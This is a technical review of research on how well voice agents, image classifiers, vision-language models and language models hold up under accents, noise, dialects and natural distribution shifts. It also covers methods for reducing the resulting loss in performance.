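All three systems in τ-Voice take in audio directly. EVA-Bench, from May 2026, also tested systems that transcribe speech first. Its simulated callers contacted an airline, a hospital's personnel department or an IT help desk. The accent was French and the noise came from a coffee shop at 15 dB. Each of the 12 systems attempted 90 scenarios three times each in every altered condition. EVA-Bench used automatic checks to discard and repeat any call in which the simulated caller departed from its instructions, so that the caller's mistakes would not count against the agent.

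The accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for transcript pipelines, but the drop varied widely between systems. The next table gives average drops, calculated from each system's results. "Mixed" systems take in audio directly but use a separate program to speak the reply.

| Type of system | Accent | Noise | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe first (7) | 10.2 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 18.4 |
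| Mixed (2) | 8.6 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Speech-to-speech (3) | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Systems that process audio directly are not always robust. One of the mixed systems, built on Gemini 3 Flash, lost 15 points with the accent. Two of the pipelines had no significant loss with the accent or the noise, and one of these, which used ElevenLabs' Scribe recogniser, lost only 0.1 points with the accent. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular system, because its type is a poor guide to robustness.

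On average, the accent and the noise together lower task completion by close to the sum of their separate drops, but individual systems differ. For gpt-realtime-1.5, neither the accent nor the noise alone lowered task completion significantly, but the two together lowered it by a significant 9.2 points.

The EVA-Bench results for noise seem to contradict *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, in which pipelines built on Whisper withstood background voices better than direct models did. In EVA-Bench, the pipeline with Whisper lost 19.5 points in coffee shop noise. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can usually judge a sentence's sentiment despite a few wrong words, but one wrong character in a booking code is enough to make a task fail.

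Noise mainly harmed the timing of speech-to-speech systems. EVA-Bench scores conversation quality separately from task completion, and its quality standard requires well-timed replies, steady progress and brief answers. With noise, the share of these systems' conversations that met this standard fell by 16 points on average, while task completion fell by only 4 points.

### Why the two studies disagree about accents

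τ-Voice and EVA-Bench both tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5. With accented speech, its score fell 11 points in τ-Voice's retail tasks but rose by a statistically insignificant 4 points in EVA-Bench. Google's models lost about 1 point in each study, though EVA-Bench tested a newer model. The xAI system, which lost the most in τ-Voice, was not in EVA-Bench.

EVA-Bench and τ-Voice differ most obviously in their voices. EVA-Bench used one French-accented voice, which native French speakers had informally checked. Only one of τ-Voice's five voices had a French accent, and three had accents from South Asia or China. A system that copes with a French accent could easily fail on the others. The pace and sound quality of τ-Voice's callers may have added to the loss.

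Neither study separates the effect of accent from that of the individual speaker, either. EVA-Bench used a different voice for the French accent, so an unusually clear speaker could have hidden a real effect. Part of the 15-point difference may also be chance, because τ-Voice's retail test was run only once. A tester could settle the question by running gpt-realtime-1.5 on a single set of tasks with several voices for each accent, all at the same pace and sound quality. EVA-Bench's software already includes Indian, Spanish and Chinese accents, but the published results cover only the French one.

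### Accent compared with language and option order

Accents had much smaller effects in a test of spoken exam questions. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) converted 400 multiple-choice questions into speech in English, Chinese and Korean. Each question had 28 versions, which combined seven regional accents, a male and a female voice, and two orders of the answer options. They gave all 11,200 versions to nine models from the Gemini, Gemma, Voxtral and Phi families.

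Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 80.1% accuracy with an American accent, 79.5% with an Indian one and 79.4% with a British one. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two Chinese accents and between the two Korean ones. Reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average and by up to 6.8. Language had the largest effect, with accuracy averaging 79.6% in English, 62.9% in Chinese and 61.9% in Korean.

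Faulty synthetic speech probably explains little of the language gap. People listened to a sample of the clips that speech recognisers had transcribed with errors, and judged only 6% to 8% of the sampled clips in each language seriously wrong.

Accents also seem less harmful in tests that use exam questions than in phone calls. A model can often work out a misheard word from the rest of a question, but when a customer spells out a name, the conversation gives no clue to the next letter. The accents tested were mostly standard regional varieties and came from a single synthesiser. Wei and colleagues repeated part of the test with cloned voices of three real speakers, and the accents still had only a small effect.

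They also compared spoken and written questions by measuring how much a model's uncertainty changes between conditions. They calculated the *entropy* of its answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all four, and averaged the differences between conditions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect of option order on this measure was 0.085 in text and 0.173 in speech, so a weakness already present in text was about twice as large in speech.

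Wei and colleagues had two models transcribe each question before answering it. This made the answers more consistent across accents, the opposite of what the EVA-Bench averages would suggest. The difference may again come from the tasks. A transcript removes the speaker's accent but can introduce errors, which do less harm in an exam question than in a booking code. The comparison measured only consistency, not accuracy.

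### From a misheard word to a wrong action

Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, describe how poor sound leads to wrong actions. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise may cause the assistant to hear "fifteen" as "fifty". A bystander may say "fifty", and the assistant may take this as a correction from the user. The user may also say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and the assistant may place the order before the user finishes the correction.

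Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio2Tool*, measured the effects of accents and noise with about 30,000 spoken commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. The language model Qwen 8B chose the right tool for 85.6% of simple commands when given the correct text, but for 78.1% when given Whisper's transcription of the speech. Across seven levels of difficulty, transcription lowered this model's score by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points.

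Commands from a second voice in the background were harder to handle. The best system, a pipeline of Whisper and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, chose the right tool in only 50.5% of these cases. The best direct model reached 41.7%.

Some wrong actions, however, come from the language model rather than from poor sound. For commands with a value, such as "Set the temperature to 72", Qwen 8B got both the tool and all the details exactly right in about 10% of cases, whether it received the correct text or a transcript. A tester who had only the results for spoken commands might have blamed the recogniser for these errors.

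The evidence on how noise affects tool use is mixed. Pahwa and colleagues report that performance fell significantly when they added noise at 15, 5 and −5 dB, while Ivry and colleagues cite an experiment by Laskar and colleagues in which noise changed tool use only modestly.

Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE for testing how noise affects an agent's actions. The tester runs the same agent on an original recording and a damaged copy, then scores the whole conversation and records how often the user had to repeat or correct something. An agent that sends a package to the wrong address, cancels the order and places the right one reaches the goal but fails the test, because it took a prohibited action. A test that checks only the final state of a database could count this as a success.

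Damage to the audio may also change what the agent should do. If a lost packet removes the word "fifteen" and nothing else reveals the number, the agent should ask for it. An agent that guesses fails under TRACE even if it guesses correctly, because guessing would send other packages to the wrong address. If the number is audible through the noise, the agent should place the order, and an unnecessary question counts as extra effort for the user.

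Tone of voice can change the correct response too. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which a user's words confirm an action but the voice sounds hesitant or afraid. A suitable reply might be to check before going ahead. A pipeline that passes on only the words can't make this distinction, however accurate its transcript is. Testers therefore should not assume that every change of tone leaves the correct response unchanged. Ayllon and colleagues, who work at the voice company Hume AI, also tested speech recognition separately on accented, emotional, noisy and multi-speaker speech, and found failures that tests on clean speech miss.

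Ivry and colleagues have not yet tested TRACE on real agents, and the scores in their worked example are hypothetical. They also warn against adding noise only to the first request. If an agent asks a caller on a noisy street to repeat the house number, the caller's reply needs the same noise.

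## Data that differs without anyone having altered it

Most robustness tests alter ordinary inputs with software, so the tester knows exactly what changed. In use, a model also processes pictures from other places, cameras and years, which differ in many ways at once. Taori, Dave and colleagues call such differences natural distribution shifts in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), in contrast to synthetic shifts such as added blur. Much of the research on natural shifts dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns image classifiers, which are simpler than current vision-language models.

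### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, meant to match the original as closely as possible. They went back to the photo site Flickr and took pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team mixed original test pictures into the grids, measured their selection frequencies, and chose new pictures to match. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had ten pictures for each of 1,000 categories.

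Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance would shift a model's accuracy by only about a point in either direction.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test pictures than older ones did, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the losses came from researchers tuning their models to the original test pictures over nearly ten years, because newer models were the product of more tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

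The way the workers' votes were used turned out to matter a great deal. The team made two more test sets from the same Flickr pictures, with these results:

| How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected per category | 93% | +2.1 |

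All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The original pictures had a selection frequency of 71%, so even the hardest new set did not look harder than the original by this measure. According to Taori and colleagues, people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues could not identify what made the new pictures harder for the models, but they suggest object size, colour filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

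### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions

ImageNetV2 imitates the original ImageNet, but products often have to work in clearly different conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose test data comes from new places, users or periods. The table shows four of them. The wildlife score is an F1 score that weights all species equally, whether rare or common, and the other scores are accuracies in percent.

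| Task | What is new in the test | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photos from automatic cameras | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos of fields | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images, worst region | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 |

A gap like this can arise because the new data is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for instance, and even a model trained there would have trouble telling the heads apart. For wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore took the familiar score from a second model, which was tested on data from the new conditions after training on some of that data. It did much better than the first model, so unfamiliarity explains most of the gap. For the tumour images, the familiar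 score comes from the original hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap may be due to harder slides.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance dropped substantially, so these gaps are not typical of all changes of place. They left out datasets in which performance did not drop substantially, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations and one on restaurant and shop reviews by different users.

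### Effective robustness

A classifier that scores higher on the original test usually scores higher on shifted data too, so a high score on shifted data is not enough to show that it is robust. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original data predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on original data)

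Here β is a line fitted to the results of ordinary models. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, in percent, is

β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2

An ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNetV2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that gets 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

The line also shows why the drop in accuracy alone can mislead. It predicts a drop of 13.6 points for a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 11.4 points for one with 80%. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% would therefore shrink the drop, even if the model's effective robustness stayed at zero.

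A straight line fitted to percentages can predict impossible scores at the extremes. This line predicts a negative score for a model with 18% accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy x, as a fraction, to its *logit*, ln(x / (1 − x)), before fitting the line, and convert the predictions back to accuracies.

A model can have positive effective robustness without being useful. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models in this group scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 did without this training. Their effective robustness was still positive because their accuracy on the original frames had fallen so far that the line predicted an even lower score.

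### Whether corruption tests predict natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to corruption carries over to natural data. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to deliberate attacks and to ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

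This is strong evidence against using an average over dozens of corruptions to predict performance on natural data in general, but weaker evidence against individual corruption tests. ImageNetV2 was never meant to contain more blur or noise than the original, so there is little reason to expect resistance to blur to help. There was also little effective robustness to predict, since the highest value among the more accurate models was about 2 points on the natural datasets of this type.

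Training on artificial changes works better when they resemble the natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved performance on real blurry photographs. Training on heavily altered pictures also gave one model an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

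### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that the close relationship between original and shifted accuracy extends far beyond ImageNetV2. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the type of model, the training time or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the same line.

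Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and

probability of a correct answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the new pictures are harder by the same amount for every classifier, all scores move down by the same distance on the Φ scale. A move of 0.35 turns 80% into about 69% and 60% into about 46%, almost exactly what the fitted line for ImageNetV2 predicts.

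The line should fit poorly when a shift is much harder for some classifiers than for others. This happened with the tumour images, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. Their original scores would have given a hospital little help in choosing among them. The line also fitted poorly for one of the simplest corruptions, random noise added independently to each pixel of small pictures, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures themselves, R² rose to 0.93.

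Later work found cases in which the line slopes downwards. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled a set of natural, correctly labelled pictures called CIFAR-10-Neg. For many standard models, as accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on this set fell by about 20 points. The researchers chose the pictures to produce this effect, so the result shows only that it is possible. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training data can cause a downward slope when there are also many irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise those errors.

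A tester may be able to check whether models' accuracy on new data follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on the old data, before paying anyone to label the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examined how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. On datasets where accuracy followed a line closely, agreement followed nearly the same line, and both relationships weakened together. If agreement between models on the new pictures bears little relation to their agreement on the old ones, the original ranking of the models is unreliable for the new pictures.

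### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures and classifies a picture by comparing it with written category names. It looked like a breakthrough in robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

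To find out why CLIP has an advantage in effective robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the captions and another on the category labels for the same pictures. Training on captions did not improve effective robustness. Of the five explanations they tested, only the greater variety of CLIP's training pictures accounted for much of its advantage.

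But a varied training set is also more likely to contain pictures like those in the test. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six sources of training data and found that none was best for every shift. For example, training on pictures from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while a different source did best on household objects seen from odd angles.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures mainly because it has trained on similar ones. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures on which researchers train open versions of CLIP. For each sketch in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to it than any picture in ImageNet's training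 data. That left out 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. The removed pictures therefore accounted for about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage over the ImageNet model.

That result does not settle the matter in favour of variety, because the training data still contained many other sketches. A model could have learned from a sketch of a cat how to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned collection, or about 12 million pictures, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it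 to build a set of 57 million photographs. CLIP models trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. The team concludes that models trained on web data only appear to generalise to new styles.

The two experiments are compatible. CLIP does not need near-copies of the test pictures in its training data, but much of its success on sketches depends on having trained on sketches of some sort. Varied training data helps largely because it leaves fewer kinds of image unfamiliar. CLIP's good results on sketches therefore give a buyer no reason to expect good results on, say, ultrasound scans.

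Part of CLIP's apparent advantage also came from the choice of baseline. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. When they predicted ImageNetV2 scores from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models looked more robust. When they used accuracy on YFCC pictures instead, the ImageNet models did. A model tends to score relatively low on a baseline test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too little for it and it appears to exceed expectations. Shi and colleagues therefore predict from both accuracies at once:

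logit(predicted accuracy) = a × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + b × logit(YFCC accuracy) + c

where a, b and c come from fitting the formula to many models. With this baseline, the gains of CLIP-type models shrank. The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders cannot build for most commercial models.

### What is still unfamiliar

A model trained on much of the web has already seen blurred and compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures in LAION with the same kinds of damage that ImageNet-C adds. They designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even in LAION, each at five strengths. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a large model pretrained on LAION, before and after further training on pictures with the same distortions. On undistorted pictures, it scored 99.8% before and 99.2% after. With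 16 categories, guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of other images stuck onto the picture | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Picture rebuilt from tiles that are themselves small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Picture redrawn in bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Overlapping geometric shapes on top | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a digital glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
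| Alternating bright and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The scores after training show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information for most answers, but also that unfamiliarity isn't the whole difficulty. Even after training, the model got a third of the pictures with stuck-on patches wrong, probably because the patches hide too much. Li and colleagues treat low scores as one sign that their pictures are unfamiliar, but familiar pictures can also be hard. Comparing image features gives better evidence. By a standard measure of distance, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40.

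Nineteen people classified the same kinds of pictures, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The best of the 58 vision models tested clearly beat the best person on patches, shapes and bright and dark squares, and roughly matched the best person on the other three distortions. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. People had been far ahead in similar tests a few years earlier, and Li and colleagues take the change as a sign that the best models have become better at handling the unexpected. However, the models often misclassified different pictures than people did, so a picture that is easy for a person may be hard for a model.

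LAION-C measures performance on pictures that almost no user will send. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists more likely sources of trouble for vision-language models: medical images, charts, documents, screenshots, and photographs with unusual lighting or viewpoints. *OODBench* (2026) offers a largely automatic way to find unfamiliar examples in existing data, so building such tests for new subjects takes less work.

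There is also recent evidence that protection against one problem can make another worse. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested CLIP, "robust" versions of CLIP and two other families of models on difficult inputs, including ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older classifier mislabeled them. The robust versions could be more vulnerable than ordinary CLIP. Ni and Goyal still consider it an open question whether developers can predict such failures before release.

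### When to add naturally collected data

A developer who wants to know whether blur is a problem worth fixing only needs a test that varies blur alone. Deciding whether a product will work in a particular place requires naturally collected data, especially if the existing test data doesn't cover the equipment or users there. Natural data is also needed when software imitates a condition badly, such as when a brightness filter is used to simulate a dark room, or when the model has probably trained on the artificial alterations used in the test.

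With data that nobody has altered, the cause of a drop in accuracy is less clear. Suppose a bank's document reader gets 92% of questions right on office scans, 88% on the same scans with added blur and 81% on photographs that customers took with their phones. The 4-point drop from added blur doesn't show how much of the 11-point drop on photographs is due to blur, because the photographs may be more or less blurred than the altered scans. They also have shadows, creases and tilted pages, and they show different documents, some of which may be harder to read. Several of these factors usually occur together, so even a large collection of customer photographs may not be enough to separate their effects.

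The bank can narrow down the cause by having its staff photograph the original documents with ordinary phones. If the reader scores 84% on these photos, photographing the pages lowers the score by about 8 points, and the remaining 3 come from the customers' documents or from how customers take pictures. The bank could then vary only the light or the angle. Each step isolates the cause further but makes the pictures less like the ones customers send, so the bank should keep 81% as its forecast.

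The number of places the data comes from also matters. Ten thousand tissue images from one new hospital give a precise score for that hospital, but only one example of how a model performs when it moves to a new hospital. A company that plans to sell to fifty hospitals would learn more from testing on 500 images from each of ten hospitals.

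## Reducing the loss

A developer who finds a drop in performance can alter inputs before they reach the model or retrain the model. Altering inputs is usually cheaper and also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. Either approach may help only with the variations it was designed for, and either may lower performance on ordinary inputs.

### Restating the request in standard form

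A language model can translate a question from dialect into the standard language before a model answers it. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) tests this with three prompts. The first describes the dialect's main features and has the model translate the question into standard American English. The second has it answer from the privacy policy. The third has it compare the answer with the user's original question and, if something is missing, send the answer back for revision, at most twice.

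The table gives GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores out of 100 for standard English and for the worst of five dialects.

| Method | Standard English | Worst dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 39.4 | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| One prompt with worked examples | 60.5 | 54.7 | 5.8 |
| Restating and checking | 60.1 | 57.6 | 2.5 |
| Restating and checking, with worked examples | 61.1 | 59.2 | 1.9 |

Much of the improvement over the plain prompt is unrelated to dialect, since the standard score also rose by more than 20 points. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because their standard scores are almost equal. Between those two, restating and checking cuts the gap between standard and dialect scores by more than half.

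These results probably overstate how well the method works. The dialect questions came from Multi-VALUE's grammar rules, which may be easier for a model to undo than a speaker's own wording. When Lin and colleagues had models rephrase questions written by real speakers, the dialect scores still fell short of the original scores for Standard English. Klisura and colleagues also report mainly on the five dialects with the lowest baseline scores, so chance may have exaggerated the original gap.

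Restating also introduces errors. The third prompt changed the answer to 23% of the questions. Of these changes, 63.4% helped and 24.1% hurt, so out of 100 questions, about 15 answers improved and 5 or 6 got worse. *ViDia2Std* (2026), which converts Vietnamese dialects into standard Vietnamese, found a similar trade-off. Conversion improved a sentiment classifier overall, but the classifier mislabeled 80 sentences, or 5% of the test set, that it had labeled correctly before conversion.

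### Asking the user

If noise has wiped out a house number, restating the input cannot recover it, but the model can ask the user for it. However, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that in ordinary use models overwhelmingly answer ambiguous questions directly instead of asking for clarification, even though they often recognise the ambiguity when told to look for it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

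Developers can add a separate module that decides when a question is worth asking. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raised agents' average success rate by 3.7% over the baselines, with 0.3 extra steps. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks with simulated users, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A module trained to ask only relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5's performance while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

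Both studies concern requests that leave something out, so they are weak evidence about requests that are complete but worded in an unfamiliar way. Asking a clarifying question about a complete request only adds work for the user. If an assistant asks speakers of one dialect more clarifying questions than it asks everyone else, those speakers have to do extra work to make up for part of the loss in performance.

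### Answering several paraphrases and voting

A system can also put several paraphrases of a question to the model and return the most common answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question has *k* paraphrases, with *k* odd, and the model answers each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

probability that the vote is correct = Σ C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*), summed over *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

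Taking a majority vote over a model's answers to five paraphrases of a question makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen. If errors were independent, voting would raise accuracy from 70% to 84% on a question the model usually gets right, but lower it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong. In practice, both changes are smaller because a model's errors on similar wordings are not independent.

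*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested labelling text by taking a vote across reworded prompts. With ten prompts, average agreement rose to 0.95 and its spread fell almost to zero, but the study notes that more consistent labels are not necessarily more correct. Votes across different models can also be consistent but wrong. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that such a vote cannot change if more than half of the models agree on an answer and each of them keeps it under every permitted alteration, but the proof doesn't require the answer to be correct.

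Voting over ten wordings also takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer. Self-paraphrasing, which puts the paraphrases into one prompt, takes less compute, but it made some weaker models give many more wrong answers.

### Cleaning images first

Cleaning a damaged picture before the model processes it can improve accuracy, but it can also remove or distort what the model needs. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) trained denoisers for 18 kinds of image damage and tested them with five vision-language models. Denoising raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on pictures with rain, but on pictures warped by elastic distortion it caused Gemini the largest accuracy drop of any model in the test.

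The quality of the restored pictures suggests why. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, the best denoiser scored 0.75 for rain and between 0.82 and 0.91 for most other damage, but only 0.51 for elastic distortion. Rain covers only parts of a picture, so a denoiser can fill the gaps from the surroundings, whereas elastic distortion moves the edges themselves. The developers trained the denoisers to minimise the squared error of each pixel. When a denoiser cannot determine where an edge belongs, it keeps this error low by averaging the possible positions, which blurs the edge and gives the model a picture that is both warped and blurred.

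According to the abstract, the full method, which also uses a language model to correct damaged questions, raised overall accuracy by up to 5.5%. For three of the five models, including Gemini, the best setup corrected the text but not the damaged picture.

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found equally uneven results with ready-made restoration programs. The table shows how well the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about text in photographs. The model scored 77.9% on the undamaged pictures.

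| Damage | Damaged picture | Restored picture |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| Random noise | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Restoration recovered about half of the loss from motion blur but none of the loss from defocus blur. On a set of mathematical questions, the restored pictures lowered the same model's scores in all five cases, by 7 to 17 points. Those results may be unreliable, because the model also scored exactly 0% on the illustrated questions of a science test after every restoration, which looks like a software fault.

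Some newer methods restore pictures selectively or not at all. In *CLEAR* (2026), the model first assesses whether the damage hides necessary information, and restores the picture only if it does. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* leaves the picture unchanged and adds small trained modules to the image encoder. These move the encoder's internal values for a damaged picture towards those for a clean one. This avoids the delay of running a separate restoration program and the risk that the program changes what the picture shows.

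### Cleaning sound first

The evidence against denoising speech is stronger. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested a popular denoiser on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, both in their original form and with nine kinds and levels of added noise. Denoising increased the word error rate of all four speech recognisers in all ten conditions, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points.

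With hospital noise at 10 dB, Whisper got 8.8% of words wrong without the denoiser and 25.8% with it. The noise itself did little harm, since Whisper's error rate was 6.5% when the same noise was barely audible. Even on the original recordings, the denoiser raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

This denoiser turns down the frequencies it classifies as noise, and its developers optimised it to make speech sound good to people. It probably also turns down faint consonants, and it leaves a processed sound that is rare in the recognisers' training data, whereas the 680,000 hours of web audio used to train Whisper included plenty of ordinary noise. The study tested only one denoiser, so one designed for speech recognition might do better.

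Computers often suppress noise by default before an application receives the sound. Developers may be able to recover some accuracy just by switching this off, and should at least test both settings.

### Training on altered inputs

Developers who can retrain a model can add altered inputs to its training data, a method called *augmentation*. Its main weakness is that a model may learn to handle only the alterations it has practised on. *AugMix*, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an influential attempt to avoid this in image classifiers. It applies several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating a picture or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. The classifier trains on

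training loss = error on the original + λ × disagreement between the predictions for the original and two blended versions

The disagreement is zero when the classifier assigns the same probabilities to all three pictures, and λ sets its weight in the loss. The team left out operations that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so that test measured transfer to unfamiliar corruptions. AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 classifier from 80.6% to 68.4% and slightly raised its accuracy on clean pictures. However, Taori and colleagues later showed that, for such methods in general, transfer to other corruptions does not imply transfer to natural data.

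*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) builds denoising into the training of vision-language models instead of running it before every answer. At the strongest level of image damage, the method improved results for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions on all 11 benchmarks, for both main models tested. One benchmark score fell slightly on clean images.

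### Training on dialect text

*Further pre-training* continues a language model's original training, next-token prediction, on new text. Developers usually follow it with *fine-tuning* on example requests and good answers, and then with *alignment training*, which rewards preferred answers. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, July 2026) measured what each stage adds. It reported further pre-training of three small open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows scores before any of this training and after fine-tuning.

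| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks in standard English | 68.4 → 64.0 | 52.9 → 49.3 | 62.8 → 50.8 |
| Such tasks in African American English | 56.1 → 65.6 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 |
| Sentiment in three other varieties | 86.1 → 90.2 | 87.1 → 84.7 | 85.2 → 82.5 |
| Sarcasm in the same varieties | 37.5 → 41.5 | 38.3 → 38.4 | 34.4 → 25.8 |
| Identifying the variety | 56.4 → 64.9 | 38.9 → 59.3 | 59.4 → 26.4 |

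Qwen improved on all four dialect tests, Gemma got worse on all four, and Llama had mixed results. All three lost accuracy in standard English. The gap between the first two rows shrank for every model, but a smaller gap alone doesn't show success. Llama's gap shrank almost entirely because its standard score fell, and Gemma's shrank while both scores fell.

Even Qwen's gain may not be due to the dialect text. Its score on African American English fell to 50.3 after further pre-training and rose to 65.6 only after fine-tuning on standard English. Without a version that had only the fine-tuning, it is unclear how much the dialect text contributed.

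Alignment training mostly had little effect on these scores, but it visibly changed how the models wrote. In a separate version of the experiment, Painter and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers in a single variety and then rewarded them for using its grammatical features. Human judges found the answers least dialectal from the method that produced the most features by automatic count. Some answers were unnatural, such as "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Developers who only want a model to understand a dialect should also check that the model hasn't started to imitate it.

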